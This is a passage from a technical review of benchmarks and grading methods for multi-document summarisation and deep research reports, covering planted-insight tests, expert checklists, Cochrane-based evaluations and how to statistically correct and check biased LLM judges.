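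Four people independently judged the coverage of 240 insights, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.77. Annotators took 13 hours to grade 200 summaries, which cost $325. GPT-4o graded the same summaries for $6.90, and its scores had a correlation of 0.716 with the annotators'. Its coverage scores were about 6 points higher than theirs on average, with a gap that ranged from 1 point for GPT-3.5's summaries to 10 points for its own. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro overrated GPT-4o's summaries just as much, so self-preference probably doesn't explain that 10-point gap. Still, if one model leads another by a few points in coverage, the difference could come from how the judge model scores them.

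### What the models scored

Laban and colleagues tested models on whole collections and on about 15,000 tokens of selected documents. Either a search program selected the documents, or the researchers made an ideal selection using their record of the insights.

| | Coverage, whole collection | Citation, whole collection | Joint, whole collection | Joint, best search program | Joint, ideal selection |
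|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0 | 51.0 | 37.8 | 36.0 | 44.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 76.2 | 22.3 | 18.0 | 31.9 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 16.2 | 11.4 | 30.8 | 43.4 |
| People | – | – | – | – | 56.1 |

When given the whole collection, seven of the nine models had joint scores below 20. The exceptions were Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 21.0. The low scores came mostly from poor citations. Claude 3 Opus had a coverage score of 76.2 even with the whole collection, but it was poor at naming the documents its facts came from.

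The human score of 56.1 comes from two annotators who wrote ten summaries in total, with up to two hours for each. They received only the ideal selection, so their score is comparable with the last column, not with the scores for whole collections. Their scores were still rising slowly towards the end of the two hours, so people with more time would probably do better.

The order of the documents also affected the results. GPT-4o's joint score rose from 11.4 to 24.1 when all the relevant documents came last, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 37.9 to 47.1 when the relevant documents came first. A developer who tests only one order could conclude that one model is better when the difference is due to the order.

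These scores are for models from 2024. *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization* (2025) used the same documents but measured how much content a summary shared with a reference summary, so its results can't update the joint scores.

### Do planted facts stand in for real ones?

Planting facts means graders don't have to read the documents, but it also removes much of what makes real collections difficult. The planted insights are short, specific and independent, so they are easy to recognise. No document refers to another or corrects it. The insights also never disagree, though Laban and colleagues point out that real sources may, for example if some students like the Pomodoro technique and others don't.

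Here, every insight on the subtopic appears in several documents and belongs in the summary. Repetition is also a less reliable guide to what to include when the collection is real, because ten newspapers may repeat one news agency's mistake while a single document has the correction.

A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. A system that can't match simple facts to the documents containing them will probably do badly on real case files too, but a high score doesn't establish that a system can handle disagreement or decide what is important.

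### How much of the rest is invented?

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, measured a "hallucination rate", the share of a summary's bullet points that match no planted insight on the requested subtopic, which coverage scores ignore. They gave five models sets of 2 to 10 documents from the same collections and asked them to summarise a subtopic, without saying how many bullet points to write. The hallucination rate reached 45% for news and 75% for conversations.

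These figures include many errors that are not fabrications. The researchers checked over 700 bullet points against the source documents, using only sets of two documents. In the news summaries, 0 to 9% of the errors were fabrications, depending on the model and instructions. Another 9 to 36% distorted a detail, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim. Most of the rest were vague, repetitive or about another subtopic. If 45% of bullet points fail to match and 9% of those are fabrications, about 4% of all bullet points are invented.

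The rate also depends on how the grader treats partial matches. Belem and colleagues counted them as correct and report that other choices made a difference of less than 5% for news but about 30% for conversations.

In another test, the models had to include only facts that appeared in more than one document. They wrote shorter summaries, but the hallucination rate for news rose by about 10 percentage points. Most of the errors in the news summaries were facts from only one document. Such a fact would pass a check against the sources, even though the summary wrongly presents it as shared.

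Models also wrote summaries when the documents contained nothing relevant. The researchers asked about subtopics that fitted the general theme but that no document discussed, and told the models to answer "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Some of these summaries may have contained true statements about other subtopics, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the documents covered the one in the question.

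### Expert summaries and a checklist

Grading syntheses of real collections requires someone who knows what matters in the documents. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used court cases from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a website where legal experts publish case summaries. Each summary takes an expert one to four hours to write. The test set has 100 cases, 20 at each of five lengths from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Most were from 2025, which reduced the risk that models had seen them in training.

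The grading uses a checklist of 26 items that legal experts designed for an earlier benchmark. The items include the filing date, the parties, the court's rulings and the terms of any settlement. For each item, a judge model lists the details in the expert's summary and in the model's summary, then compares the two lists. If the expert's summary includes four rulings and the model's includes three, two of which match, precision is 2 ÷ 3 and recall is 2 ÷ 4. F1 is calculated from the entries for all items pooled together, so in a case with a dozen rulings, the rulings affect the score far more than the filing date does.

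A checklist can't anticipate everything. Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the expert summaries contained facts outside it, with an average of 6.8. The judge extracts these leftover facts from both summaries and compares them in the same way. It also rates how closely the model's style resembles the expert's, on a scale that the researchers convert to 0–100. The overall score is:

> Score = 0.9 × [(1 − *r*) × checklist F1 + *r* × leftover F1] + 0.1 × style

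Here *r* is the share of the expert's summary that the checklist doesn't cover, which averages 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 12 models, had a checklist F1 of 59.1, a leftover F1 of 7.3 and a style score of 71.0. With the average *r*, its overall score is about 0.9 × (0.89 × 59.1 + 0.11 × 7.3) + 0.1 × 71.0 = 55.2. The paper's results table gives 55.4; the difference arises because *r* varies from case to case. The 51.0 in the paper's text is the model's score on the 256,000-token cases only.

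Even the best leftover F1, GPT-4.1's, was only 17.3. Once the checklist stops specifying what to include, models and experts choose mostly different facts.

### Omission or hallucination?

Gemini 2.5 Pro's checklist precision was 66.6 and its recall was 55.3. Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit information more often than they invent it. That conclusion is reasonable, but the judge compares the model's summary only with the expert's, not with the case files, so a correct detail that the expert left out also lowers precision. A precision of 66.6 therefore doesn't mean that a third of the information was false.

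Summary length explains some of the omissions. The experts' summaries averaged 885 words and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 476. For the longest cases, the experts wrote 1,339 words and Gemini only 560. Gemini's recall fell from 63.6 for the shortest cases to 47.9 for the longest, while its precision rose slightly. GPT-5 wrote about twice as much as Gemini, averaging 943 words, but its recall was only three points higher.

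The models did well on single facts but poorly on rare ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 for filing dates but between 0 and 0.12 for three items about settlements. Only 8 of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so the exact settlement scores mean little. The information was often in the files, though. When models filled in the checklist one chunk of the files at a time, recall was 28 points higher than the average for the five best models' summaries. This comparison favors the chunk-by-chunk method, because a checklist can be as long as it needs to be.

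### Sending agents into the case files

Most collections have no expert summary. For these, Dou and colleagues built an agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result. Its job is to fill in the checklist from the case files, so that a grader can then compare the checklist with a summary. It has six tools:

- one lists the documents and their lengths
- one reads up to 10,000 tokens of a document
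- one searches the documents for a pattern of text
- one shows what the checklist already contains
- one adds entries
- one replaces or corrects entries

Every entry needs a quotation and its location. To save tokens, the program shows the model the full results of only its last five actions, with short notes on up to 95 earlier ones. Unlike retrieve-then-verify, the agent can use what it has just read to decide where to look next.

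The researchers tested the method by comparing its checklists with ones made by people. Four undergraduates they had trained filled in the 26 items from 40 expert summaries, which took the largest share of the study's 160 hours of annotation. The table shows how closely the automatic checklists matched the students' checklists.

| Model | Source of the checklist | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Expert summary | 72.2 |
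| GPT-4.1 | All the case files at once | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, 26 agents | Passages the agents chose | 43.5 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Case files, chunk by chunk | 38.8 |

With one agent for each checklist item, a small open-weight model came close to GPT-4.1 and used 36% fewer tokens. It also used 59% fewer tokens than when it read the files chunk by chunk. Reading chunk by chunk found more of the expected entries, but the model's mistakes stayed in the checklist as it moved through the files.

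The agents' F1 of 43.5 is low for an answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries matched the experts' with an F1 of 59.1, so when a summary disagrees with the agents, the agents may be wrong. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of cases, and the agents lost points for true details that the expert had left out. For now, the agents' quotations are probably more useful than their scores, because a lawyer can trace them to the files.

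To save time, the annotators made the human labels by correcting GPT-5's checklists, which may have helped GPT-5 rank first at extracting checklists from summaries. Even so, GPT-5 scored well below the agreement among three annotators who worked on the same summaries, which averaged an F1 of 83.6. Style was much harder to judge. No model judge had a kappa above 0.16 with the annotators, and the annotators' alpha among themselves was only 0.32. Style counts for only a tenth of the overall score, and the ranking of models stayed stable when the researchers changed its weight.

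The researchers also tested the agents on ten reviews of medical research, using a new 29-item checklist. The agents had the highest F1, 39.5, and used at least 77% fewer tokens than the other methods. But each collection was a single review that the researchers had split into sections, so the results don't show that the agents can handle separate medical studies that disagree.

### When the documents disagree

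The medical reviews came from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. For a systematic review, experts collect the studies on a question, judge how reliable they are and draw a conclusion from all of them. These reviews are useful for testing syntheses because the experts have already decided how to interpret conflicting results.

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews, as full texts or abstracts. The models answered 284 questions about whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. DeepSeek V3 did best, matching 62.4% of the reviews' conclusions. The models did worst when the right answer was that the effect was uncertain, because they tended to give a definite answer instead.

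Polzak and colleagues counted a study as agreeing with a review if DeepSeek V3 gave the review's answer after reading that study alone. The model was right on 92% of the questions when every study agreed with the review, and on 41% when none did. The researchers take this as a sign that models don't question weak evidence, but part of the gap comes from how they measured agreement. The model was bound to do well on questions it had already answered correctly from each study.

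The models also had full texts for only 114 of the 329 studies. The abstracts included the main numbers, but a reader often needs the full text to see that a trial was badly run. Prompting the models to consider each study's design and strength of evidence didn't solve the problem.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but they don't show how well a model writes a synthesis. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, had models search the web and write a paragraph in answer to the question behind a Cochrane review. A model judge split the paragraph into facts and labelled each one as supported by the review, contradicted by it or neither. The scores are:

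> Precision = share of facts supported × (1 − share of facts contradicted)
>
> Recall = share of the review's concluding facts that the paragraph includes

If the review supports six of ten facts and contradicts one, precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the review didn't mention that one fact, precision would be 0.60. So a statement that a harmful drug is safe may lower precision by only 0.06 more than a harmless detail from another study that the review doesn't mention.

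Agents can score highly on this test by finding the review and copying its conclusion, so the researchers blocked Cochrane's pages and anything published after the review. On 268 recent questions, the block lowered the F1 of the best of the eight main systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, from 0.508 to 0.337. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 0.411 with the review blocked. Submitting the review's own conclusion scored 0.95, so systems could still improve a lot.

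Search was seldom the main problem. Jung and colleagues found failures of synthesis, such as overstating very uncertain evidence, in 18 of the 20 logs they examined, and failures of search or source selection in 6. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower when it could search with the review blocked (0.300) than when it answered without tools (0.332).

They also report that, depending on the system, between 45 and 84% of the paragraphs contradicted the review at least once. These figures may be too high. The judge agreed with doctors about as well as two doctors agreed with each other, but for precision that meant a kappa of only about 0.5, and the test set had only 19 contradicted facts. Paragraphs with more facts are also more likely to be wrongly flagged, as are summaries with more segments. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of sound facts, it would flag 46% of paragraphs that had 20 facts and no contradictions.

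A grader can also look for disagreement without a review. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a judge decide whether the retrieved sources conflict on an important point, then whether the answer acknowledges the conflict. Differences in detail or wording don't count. The judge marks an answer "conflict missed" if it blends conflicting sources into one conclusion. Checking single claims would miss this error, since each claim may have a source that supports it.

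Acknowledging a conflict between sources isn't always right, because one of them may be wrong. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests how research agents handle a wrong source by adding one plausible document with a conflicting answer to a set of accurate records. The agents did not consistently check the records when the added document contained a direct answer.

### Grading research reports

The agents in these studies are often called deep research agents, a growing class of products that search the web and write long reports with citations. The set of documents isn't fixed in advance, so graders usually score the report's text and its citations separately.

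*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) has a widely used method for the text. A model judge scores the report and a reference report on comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well they follow the instructions. As *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) sets out, the final score is:

> Final score = report's score ÷ (report's score + reference's score)

A report rated as highly as the reference gets 0.5, and one rated half as highly gets 0.33. Both papers used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research got the best comprehensiveness score in *DeepResearch Bench*. The agent may have deserved that score, but a judge from another company would have made the result more convincing.

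The same agent also had the most supported citations, about 111 per report, but a larger share of Perplexity's citations were accurate. Agents can therefore rank differently on the number of supported citations than on citation accuracy.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) separates two other measures. Citation faithfulness is the share of cited claims that their sources support, while claim groundedness is the share of all claims that a grader can verify with outside evidence. If a report makes 100 claims and cites sources for 40, and those sources support 36, its citation faithfulness is 90%, whether or not the other 60 are true. *ReportBench* (2025) checks uncited claims separately.

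A claim may need several sources to support it, but *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) compares a claim with each cited source separately. For example, if a report cites one trial in children and one in adults to show that a drug works in both groups, neither trial alone supports the whole claim. On a scale from 0 to 2, this method's factuality scores differed from experts' by 0.29 on average, which is close enough to spot a very bad report but not to separate two similar ones.

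Some systems add another step where errors can enter. In those that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, one agent plans the report, others write short research notes, and another writes the report from the plan and notes. Annotators check the report's sentences against the plan, the notes and a list of sources, which helps them find the agent that made a mistake. But a sentence can match a note and still be false if the note misreports a web page, just as an error in a chapter summary can pass into the summary of a book.

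### Why good citations don't make a balanced synthesis

Suppose five equally good trials have tested a drug, and two found a benefit while three found none. A report cites only the two favourable trials, describes both correctly and concludes that the drug works. Its citation accuracy is 100% because every citation supports its sentence. But the report omits the three trials that found no benefit, and a grader who opens only the cited pages won't notice the omission.

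Coverage scores can catch this if someone knows that the other trials exist. The people who build a planted collection know what it contains, and the experts who write a systematic review find the relevant trials through months of work. For a report on a new question, the grader may have only the sources that the agent chose.

*Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) shows that faithfulness to sources and factual accuracy can differ widely. It compared statements in generated articles with the sources they cited and with Wikipedia articles that had met the site's quality standards. Of all the systems, a LangChain agent using GPT-4.1 contradicted its own sources least often (2.94% of cases) but contradicted Wikipedia most often (24.69%). Some of the contradictions with Wikipedia may be due to Wikipedia's mistakes, but the most likely reason for most of them is that the agent accurately reported unreliable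 pages.

An answer can be one-sided even when its sources are reliable. *DeepTRACE* (2025) asked search products debated questions and checked whether the answers presented more than one side. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the questions, and Microsoft Copilot's to 94.8%. A one-sided answer can be appropriate when the evidence clearly favors one side, so a grader has to know the evidence before deciding whether an answer should have been more balanced.

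*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) tries to estimate what the unread documents would have added. What an agent finds early affects what it searches for next and when it stops, so the documents it reads are a selective sample. The proposed correction predicts which conclusion each retrieved document supports, then uses the recorded probability of the agent choosing each document to estimate the average for all of them. On medical review questions, reversing the ranking of the documents changed this estimate 39% less than it changed a plain average of the documents read. But the estimate was only 9% closer than the plain average to the true average of the retrieved documents, and it can't account for a trial that the search never found.

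## When can an imperfect grader still rank summarisers correctly?

Every automatic grader described so far misses some errors and flags some sound claims. How much this matters depends on what the grader is used for. An editor needs to find the false claims in a summary, a publisher may want an overall score, and a developer may only need to know which of two summarisers makes fewer errors. A grader can be too inaccurate for the editor and the publisher but still good enough for the developer.

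### Why random mistakes matter less in a ranking

Suppose a grader catches 50% of false claims (its detection rate) and wrongly flags 5% of true ones (its false-alarm rate). As a judge in FABLES, Claude 3 Opus did slightly better, at 59% and 5%. The share of claims that a grader flags is:

> Apparent error rate = true error rate × detection rate + (1 − true error rate) × false-alarm rate

Take one summariser that gets 2% of its claims wrong and another that gets 8% wrong:

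- 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 5.9%
- 0.08 × 0.50 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 8.6%

The order is right, but a fourfold difference has shrunk to about one and a half.

This grader would be of little use to the editor, since 83% of its flags on the better summariser's claims are false alarms. It wouldn't help the publisher much either, because a faultless summary of 24 claims gets 1.2 flags on average and one with two false claims gets 2.1, but chance often shifts the count by one.

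A developer with 100 summaries from each summariser would see about 142 flags for one and 206 for the other, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But the developer needs about seven times as many claims as with a perfect grader to be equally sure of the difference.

Random mistakes largely cancel out in this comparison because they affect both summarisers at the same rates. As long as the detection rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, the summariser with more false claims will get more flags in the long run. But if the mistakes are systematic, so that the grader's rates depend on who wrote the summary, the ranking can be wrong however many claims the developer checks.

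### Recovering the true error rate

Someone who knows the grader's two rates can turn the formula around:

> True error rate = (apparent error rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the two summarisers, this correction gives (5.9 − 5) ÷ 45 = 2% and (8.6 − 5) ÷ 45 = 8%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

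In practice, the developer has to estimate the two rates from a sample of human labels, and small mistakes in them matter. If the developer assumes a false-alarm rate of 5% but the real rate is 6%, the better summariser's corrected error rate comes out at 4.2%, about twice the true figure. If the real false-alarm rate is 4%, the corrected error rate comes out slightly below zero.

Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty of the human sample in their confidence interval. They make small adjustments for sample size, but the main part is this variance:

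> Variance ≈ [*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *t*²*d*(1 − *d*)/*u* + (1 − *t*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*v*] ÷ (*d* − *f*)²

Here *a* is the apparent error rate, *t* the corrected error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The grader has checked *n* claims, and people have labelled *u* claims as unfaithful and *v* as faithful. With 2,400 graded claims and a human-labelled sample the size of FABLES's (69 unfaithful and 654 faithful claims), the 8% estimate has a margin of error of almost 5 percentage points either way.

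Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because nearly all the claims are faithful. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten faithful and ten unfaithful claims, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two. In this example, the best division would be about five faithful claims for every unfaithful one.

The correction can also make error estimates less accurate. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tried it on several systems' summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They measured the grader's rates on one system and applied them to the others. On average, the uncorrected error rates were off by 3.9 percentage points and the corrected ones by 15.3. When they measured the grader's rates on the system with the fewest errors, the corrected figures were off by 65.6 points, because that system had made too few errors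 to estimate those rates properly.

A better method was to adjust the cut-off on the grader's claim scores until the share of flagged claims matched the error rate from human judgements for one system. This reduced the average error in the estimated error rates for the other systems to 1.9 points. Choosing the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy raised it to 14.8 points, so the best cut-off for judging individual claims can be a bad one for estimating error rates.

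### How a ranking flips

If the grader's detection rate and false-alarm rate are the same for both summarisers, correcting for them can't change the summarisers' order, because the correction subtracts the same number from both figures and divides both by the same number. It only restores the size of the gap. The order can be wrong if the rates differ, for instance because one summariser makes subtler errors. In this invented example, the false-alarm rate is 5% for both, and the last column assumes a detection rate of 50% for both.

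| Summariser's errors | True error rate | Detection rate | Apparent error rate | After shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 8% | 20% | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Obvious | 5% | 70% | 8.3% | 7.2% |

The worse summariser appears better, and the correction more than doubles its apparent lead. Using each summariser's own detection rate would recover the true figures.

Differences in the false-alarm rate can be just as harmful. In the earlier example, suppose the grader wrongly flags 8% of the better summariser's true claims instead of 5%, perhaps because that summariser paraphrases more. Its apparent error rate rises to 8.8%, and it ranks below a summariser that makes four times as many errors.

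Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind outside summarisation. Two models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, and Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, rated Gemma 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same detection and false-alarm rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 38 points for Qwen's answers but by only 9 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

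Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts with a model's accuracy on a sample of answers labelled by people, then adjusts it by comparing the judge's scores on that sample with its scores on all the answers. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5.

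Even small differences in the judge's error rates between two models can mislead when the models are nearly tied. On maths questions, Gemma and Qwen were only 0.3 points apart, and the judge's performance didn't differ clearly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

### Do graders treat all summarisers alike?

In FABLES, GPT-4 Turbo caught a much smaller share of the unfaithful claims in its own summaries than in other models'. Zhong and Litman (2025) provide broader evidence in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* that graders do worse on some summarisers than on others. They tested 11 graders on four collections of human-labelled summaries of long documents, such as scientific papers and government reports. One collection, UniSumEval, has summaries by three generations of models. The table shows how strongly graders'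 scores correlated with the share of each summary's sentences that people had judged faithful.

| Grader | Summaries by BART and T5 | By open-weight language models | By GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| FineSurE | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| AlignScore | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

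For summaries by the strongest models, all the graders except Gemini were no better than random scores, and Gemini was only slightly better. Zhong and Litman think this is because stronger models make subtler errors. Another likely reason is that these summaries contain few errors, so the human scores vary little and there is less for a grader to predict. A grader with a low correlation within this group may still be able to distinguish a strong summariser from a weak one. But the low correlation suggests that these graders can't identify which of two summaries by strong models is more faithful.

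The graders also raised many false alarms. FineSurE, which has a language model check each sentence and name the type of error, flagged 1,129 of the 5,299 sentences in UniSumEval (21%), though annotators had found errors in only 392 (7%). By the paper's figures, it caught about 73% of those errors and wrongly flagged about 17% of the error-free sentences.

Some of these false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), two experts checked UniSumEval's labels, which had a balanced accuracy of only 80% against the experts' own labels.

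Copying from the source can also mislead a grader. Godbole and Jia tested five graders on 11 datasets of summaries and other generated text. The graders tended to reject faithful claims that heavily paraphrased the source, and they caught only about half of the unfaithful summary sentences that copied most of their wording from it. A summariser that copies could therefore look more faithful than one that paraphrases, even if both make the same number of errors.

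Godbole and Jia checked whether the graders found significant differences between the same pairs of systems as people did. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of pairs on average and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B about 20%. In every mistake, either the grader found a significant difference and people did not, or the reverse. No grader found a significant difference in the opposite direction from people. This is encouraging for large differences, but most of the pairs were too close for the human labels to separate, so there were few chances to observe a reversal.

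### The order of the source

A grader's accuracy can also depend on where in the source the evidence appears. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) combined eight human-labelled sets of summaries of meetings, stories, scientific papers and other long texts. The average source length ranged from about 770 to 7,600 words across the sets, much shorter than a novel. GPT-4o, given the full source, had an average balanced accuracy of 64.1%.

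For five of the sets, they rearranged the documents or sections in each source, putting those most similar to the summary first, in the middle or last. The largest change this made to GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on each set ranged from 2.4 to 7.8 points. The 7.8-point change was on MultiNews, where each source is several news articles in no particular order, and accuracy rose from 52.2% to 60.0% when the most relevant articles came first. Average accuracy was 63.3% with the relevant text first, 61.7% with it in the middle and 63.1% with it last.

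Wan and colleagues conclude that the judge neglects the middle of the source. The averages are consistent with this, but they differ by less than two points, and the MultiNews set has only 90 summaries. The evidence that order matters is stronger than the evidence for any particular pattern. Summarisers may draw on different parts of the source, and the judge would then be more accurate for some than for others, which could distort the ranking. A developer can test for this by rearranging the documents and checking whether the ranking changes, though the chapters of a novel have to stay in order.

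Wan and colleagues recommend checking each summary sentence against one document at a time and keeping the best result. For GPT-4o, this was almost as accurate as using the full source (63.3%). The order of the documents can't affect the result, but like other methods that keep the best single piece, this one can't combine evidence from two documents.

### Yes/no labels or continuous scores?

The choice of human labels can decide which grader looks best. Zhong and Litman compared yes/no labels, which mark a whole summary as unfaithful if any sentence is unfaithful, with continuous scores, which measure the share of faithful sentences. Some of their summaries average 15 sentences or more, and a yes/no label treats one error in such a summary the same as ten.

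On UniSumEval, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on the yes/no labels was 52.7%, slightly below AlignScore's 53.7%. But GPT-4o's correlation with the continuous scores was 0.51, while AlignScore's was only 0.21. A developer who looked only at balanced accuracy would have chosen AlignScore, which is much worse at estimating how much of a summary is faithful.

The yes/no result is poor partly because of the cut-off. A summary passed if its sentences' scores averaged at least 0.5, but its human label was "unfaithful" if it contained even one error. A stricter cut-off might have improved the graders' balanced accuracy.

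Zhong and Litman recommend continuous scores for long summaries unless the labels are very skewed. That makes sense for ranking summarisers by error rate, but yes/no labels are more useful when a single error is unacceptable, for example in a summary that a doctor will rely on.

### Do judges have favourites?

The most recent evidence comes from *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, in which Liu and colleagues also had the five summarising models rank all six summaries of each source, including the human one. The models agreed with the human majority on 72 to 84% of pairs, depending on the model and the quality it was judging. A third of the pairs included the human summary, which people usually preferred, so agreement on pairs of model summaries may have been lower.

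The main results exclude each model's ratings of its own summaries. When the researchers included those ratings, every model's score rose relative to that of the human summaries. The average gap in faithfulness between Claude Opus 4.6's summaries and the human ones fell from 0.49 to 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Claude was only one of five judges, so it must have favoured its own summaries by about 1.15 points more than the other judges did. For the other models, the same calculation gives a difference of between 0.3 and 1 point.

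Liu and colleagues describe self-preference as a marginal effect, since the human summaries stayed ahead on faithfulness and informativeness. But it was large enough to change the order of the models, moving Claude from fourth to second on faithfulness when self-ratings were counted. Excluding self-ratings is better but imperfect, because each model is then rated by a different panel of judges, and the strictest judge's own summaries gain an advantage from not being rated by it.

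Min and colleagues also found systematic bias in how models assess their own summaries. Neither study shows whether a judge also favours other models from the same company, so using a judge from the summariser's company remains a risk.

Some judges may prefer machine-written summaries in general. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models choose between human and model-written summaries of about 100 words. They showed each pair in both orders and counted only choices that stayed the same. The judges rarely chose the human summary, and most of them chose the model's summary more often when its wording differed more from the human one. Nobody checked which summaries were better, so some of these preferences may have been right. The much larger judges in Liu and colleagues' study ranked human summaries above each model's 70 to 95% of the time, so the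 bias may not apply to current leading models.

Length and tone can also sway a judge. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small open-weight judges pairs of summaries with the same meaning. Either adding redundant text to one summary or rewriting it in a more confident tone shifted 4 to 11% of the verdicts in its favour. Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency raised this to 8 to 14%.

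A stricter procedure reduced it to 2% or less. The judge first wrote notes that quoted the texts, then scored the summaries using only those notes. But with this procedure the judges called 82 to 94% of the equivalent pairs ties when there was nothing to sway them. A judge that calls everything a tie would resist padding too, so a fair test would also need pairs in which one summary is better. The source documents were short, at 500 to 1,200 tokens, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

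### How to check a grader

A developer can find out whether a grader is good enough for a particular comparison by having people label some of the same claims. A sound check needs the following:

- **Similar sources.** The labelled claims should come from sources of the same kind and length as those in the real comparison. On summaries of interviews, Godbole and Jia's five graders all had a balanced accuracy of 68 to 72%, but three of them underestimated the systems' error rates and two overestimated them.
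- **Every summariser.** Labels for only one summariser can't show whether the grader treats the others differently. If possible, all of them should summarise the same books, and the judge should not be one of them.
- **Enough unfaithful claims.** With 100, a detection rate of 50% has a margin of about 10 points either way. GPT-4 Turbo's 3 out of 17 on its own summaries in FABLES is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6 to 41%.
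- **Separate rates.** The report should give the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for each summariser, since overall accuracy hides both.
- **Intervals.** These should cover the human sample as well as the graded claims. Claims about the same book aren't independent, so it is safer to resample whole books than single claims.

The labels should also come from more than one round of checking, since a single group of readers can miss many errors.

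All this can cost more than the grader saves. To find 100 unfaithful claims from a summariser with an 8% error rate, people would have to label about 1,250 claims, which would cost about $2,060 at the rate in FABLES. At a 2% error rate, they would have to label 5,000 claims, which would cost $8,250. Planted errors are cheaper, but they may be easier to detect than real ones.

From those 1,250 labels alone, the developer could estimate the error rate at 8%, with a margin of about 1.5 points if the claims were independent. Using the labels to correct the grader's verdicts on another 2,400 claims would give a margin of about 4 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the grader. PPI++ combines the labels and verdicts more efficiently, but with this grader it would narrow the 1.5-point margin by only about a tenth, even with an unlimited number of graded claims.

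A grader therefore saves work mainly when one set of labels can be reused for many comparisons, such as those between prompts for the same model. A new prompt can still change the kinds of errors the model makes, so someone should label a small sample from each new version before relying on the old rates.
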